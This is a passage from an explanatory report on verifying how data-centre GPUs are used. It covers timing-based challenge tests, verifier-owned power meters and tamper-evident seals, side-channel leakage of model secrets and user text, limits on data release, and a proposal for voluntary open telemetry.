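Monfared and colleagues tried a method that doesn't use the chip's readings at all. The verifier sends the GPU a calculation, checks the answer and measures how long it took. A GPU that is busy with other work should answer more slowly. They built four tests, each of which uses a different part of the chip:

| Test | What the GPU has to do | What delays the answer |
|---|---|---|
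| Hash puzzle | Try inputs until one produces a small enough hash (a short fingerprint of data) | Other work that needs memory or general-purpose circuits |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices until a product has a small enough hash | Other work on the matrix circuits |
| Sequential puzzle | Square a large number many times, starting each time from the last result | Other work on the general-purpose circuits |
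| Memory test | Calculate a hash from random data stored on the GPU | Moving that data off the GPU |

The first two tests depend on luck. If the GPU makes R attempts per second and each succeeds with probability p, the average solving time is 1 ÷ (R × p), and the standard deviation of individual times is about as large. Averaging over n puzzles reduces the standard deviation to 1/√n of the average. With 20 puzzles, roughly the minimum that Monfared and colleagues recommend, this is still 22%, so the verifier could easily miss a 10% slowdown. The sequential puzzle has a fixed number of steps, so its timing varies much less.

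The verifier can check a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. If the GPU returns C as the product of A and B, the verifier picks a random list of numbers r and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, allowing for rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing this check, and at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five. For matrices 32,768 numbers wide, which the researchers used on an H100, five checks take about 2,200 times fewer operations than the multiplication.

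On an older GPU, the T4, running a language model with 1.1 billion parameters alongside the hash puzzle delayed the answers moderately, and running one with 7 billion delayed them more. Larger models also caused longer delays in the matrix puzzle on the H100.

The memory test gave the clearest result. The researchers filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then requested a hash of it at unpredictable times. Answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory. When a 72-billion-parameter model also ran on the GPU, the GPU's memory couldn't hold both the model and the random data, so some of the data moved to main memory and the answers were noticeably late.

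This test has little effect on power draw or speed, but it takes up three-quarters of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory, which an honest operator would want for its own models. The other three tests run continuously, so they use more power and slow the operator's work.

Monfared and colleagues didn't set thresholds or measure error rates. They ran the tests alongside inference, and a late answer shows only that the GPU was busy, not whether it was training. The tests may therefore be most useful for confirming that chips the operator has declared idle are idle. The tests also run on the operator's untrusted hardware, as Kimpson and colleagues point out in their energy study.

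### Sensors that the verifier owns

A current probe or power meter does not rely on the operator's software, but the verifier has to install it in the operator's building and make sure nobody interferes with it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to require physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. In their detection study, Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier owns the meter and that any tampering would be evident.

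Baker and colleagues propose safeguards for both sides, including several to reassure operators. All parties would use the same simple, published sensor design. Operators could watch the sensors being made, scan them for added parts and take apart a random sample. The sensors would have no internet connection, so they couldn't easily send data out or receive a command to sabotage the site.

The sensors would come from suppliers the verifier trusts, in enclosures that reveal any tampering. Inspectors would open only a random sample. If someone had tampered with 1% of the sensors at a large site, checking 300 would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Enclosures that prevent tampering would be much harder to build than ones that only reveal it.

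Even a trustworthy meter will undercount if some of the chips' electricity bypasses it. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the site's wiring and compare the meter's reading with the cooling and electrical equipment. Tamper-evident cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses at nuclear sites, could monitor the equipment between visits.

These safeguards are easier to apply to a few sensors than to many. Meta's 150 MW site would need about 83,000 probes to cover every GPU, but only about 2,300 meters to cover every rack of 36 GPUs. Measuring a single chip precisely might also require a new part between the chip and its power supply, which would change the server's design. A few standard meters could cover a whole site, though less precisely.

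### What a power trace can give away

Gargiulo and Kulp cite several studies in which researchers used physical signals to recover confidential information about AI models. The magnetic field around a GPU's power cables can reveal a neural network's architecture, and some studies also recovered weights. An AI company may treat both as trade secrets.

Monitoring can also leak users' text. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts for each token depends on what the user wrote, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite two studies that reconstructed text from these choices. A verifier monitoring such a model closely enough might learn something about customers who have nothing to do with the agreement.

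Rahman and Tajdari describe their on-chip readings as privacy-preserving because the software doesn't access the model's weights, data or code. A magnetic probe doesn't read these directly either, so this argument isn't enough on its own. Their coarse sampling, at one reading per second, probably protects the operator's secrets better.

### Collecting and releasing less

Lowering the sampling rate is the simplest way to limit leakage. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier stayed accurate with far fewer readings. They didn't test how much confidential information remained at the lower rate, so their results don't show whether sampling less often would protect an operator's secrets.

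A meter for detecting the training cycle could be far coarser. In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues needed only two readings a second from a whole facility. At two bytes per reading, that is about 0.35 megabytes a day, compared with 1.7 terabytes a day from one full-speed GPU probe. The size of a recording limits how much information it can leak. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, so copying it through this meter would take more than 6,000 years even if the readings carried only weight data.

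A facility meter measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips, which would probably hide any one user's request. Its readings could still reveal when a training run started or failed and how long each step took. Someone who knew the details of the model and the cluster could then calculate the run's MFU from the step time, and a company might not want competitors to know that figure.

Keeping the recordings on site would reduce this risk. Baker and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's practice, in which inspectors read a device's logs at the facility while the owner's staff supervise. More demanding analysis could run on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the verifier supplies and secures. The operator would control the room around it, limit how much data could leave and check that inspectors didn't carry any out.

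The strictest rule would let the verifier receive only a verdict, such as whether the power trace matched the declared work. One yes-or-no answer a day adds up to 365 bits a year, or less than 50 bytes. The operator would need to confirm that the software released nothing else, and the verifier would need to confirm that the verdict came from the agreed test.

A verdict alone gives auditors little to go on when they investigate an alarm, and the false-alarm rates of current detectors suggest there could be many alarms. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors receive a fixed amount of further information, such as which declared job needs a closer look. They also suggest using AI agents as auditors, because an agent could examine confidential data freely and then have its memory erased. As of 2025, they didn't know when agents would be reliable enough for this.

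Publishing the details of the test lets outside experts look for weaknesses and helps both sides trust it, but it could also help a dishonest operator prepare for it. Baker and colleagues think it may be best to publish some checks and keep others confidential.

### Open telemetry as a first step

Some supporters of compute verification want to start with the readings that chips already provide, even though operators could forge them. Under their plan, publicly funded computing centres would volunteer to publish their telemetry and label each job as training, inference or something else. Frontier AI companies run jobs at the right scale but probably wouldn't publish such labels, while individual researchers could label their jobs but rarely have large clusters.

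Switzerland's Alps supercomputer is one candidate. It has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and its users include the developers of Apertus, a language model with published weights and training data. Telemetry from training such a model would reveal little that isn't already public.

Supporters compare the idea with satellite navigation. When Europe's Galileo system failed for about a week in July 2019, the public had no independent way to see what its satellites were doing. Within about two months, volunteers had built a network of receivers to monitor them. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signals to everyone and the EU publishes the format. But GPU telemetry stays inside the data centre unless the operator chooses to share it.

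That difference is the main objection to a voluntary scheme. The operators that join are likely to be the ones nobody is worried about, and their data can't show what an unwilling operator is doing. A company might also cite its participation as a reason to reject stricter checks.

The objection rules out treating open telemetry as proof of compliance, but the data can still be useful for research because a public computing centre has little reason to forge its readings. Labelled recordings from a large cluster could show how often a detector mistakes ordinary serving for training, which none of the current studies has measured at that scale. Adding recordings from an external meter would also show how much of the training cycle seen at the chips is still visible at the edge of the building.

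### What remains to be built

Baker and colleagues list two main hardware tasks for off-chip sensors. Engineers need to design and manufacture suitable sensors, or find existing ones, and develop tamper-proof enclosures for servers. The verifier would also need the trusted clusters and tests that can detect when declared code or data has been designed to mislead it.

They recommend starting with development and pilot programmes, perhaps through voluntary commitments by companies or work with government AI safety institutes. Leading security experts would then try to defeat the equipment, for instance in an international competition, before anyone mass-produced it.

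Funding has been small compared with the cost of the chips. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the approach behind Petrie and Aarne's secure processor. In 2025, a funder announced a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, not all of it for verification. At the time, little or no work was under way on most of the problems on the list.

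A coarse facility meter is probably the easiest of these devices to pilot, because it needs few sensors and reveals relatively little. A willing data centre could install one, let both sides inspect it and compare its recordings with a log of the jobs that ran. The pilot could test the seals, inspections and limits on data release even if the cycle detector turned out to need a different meter.
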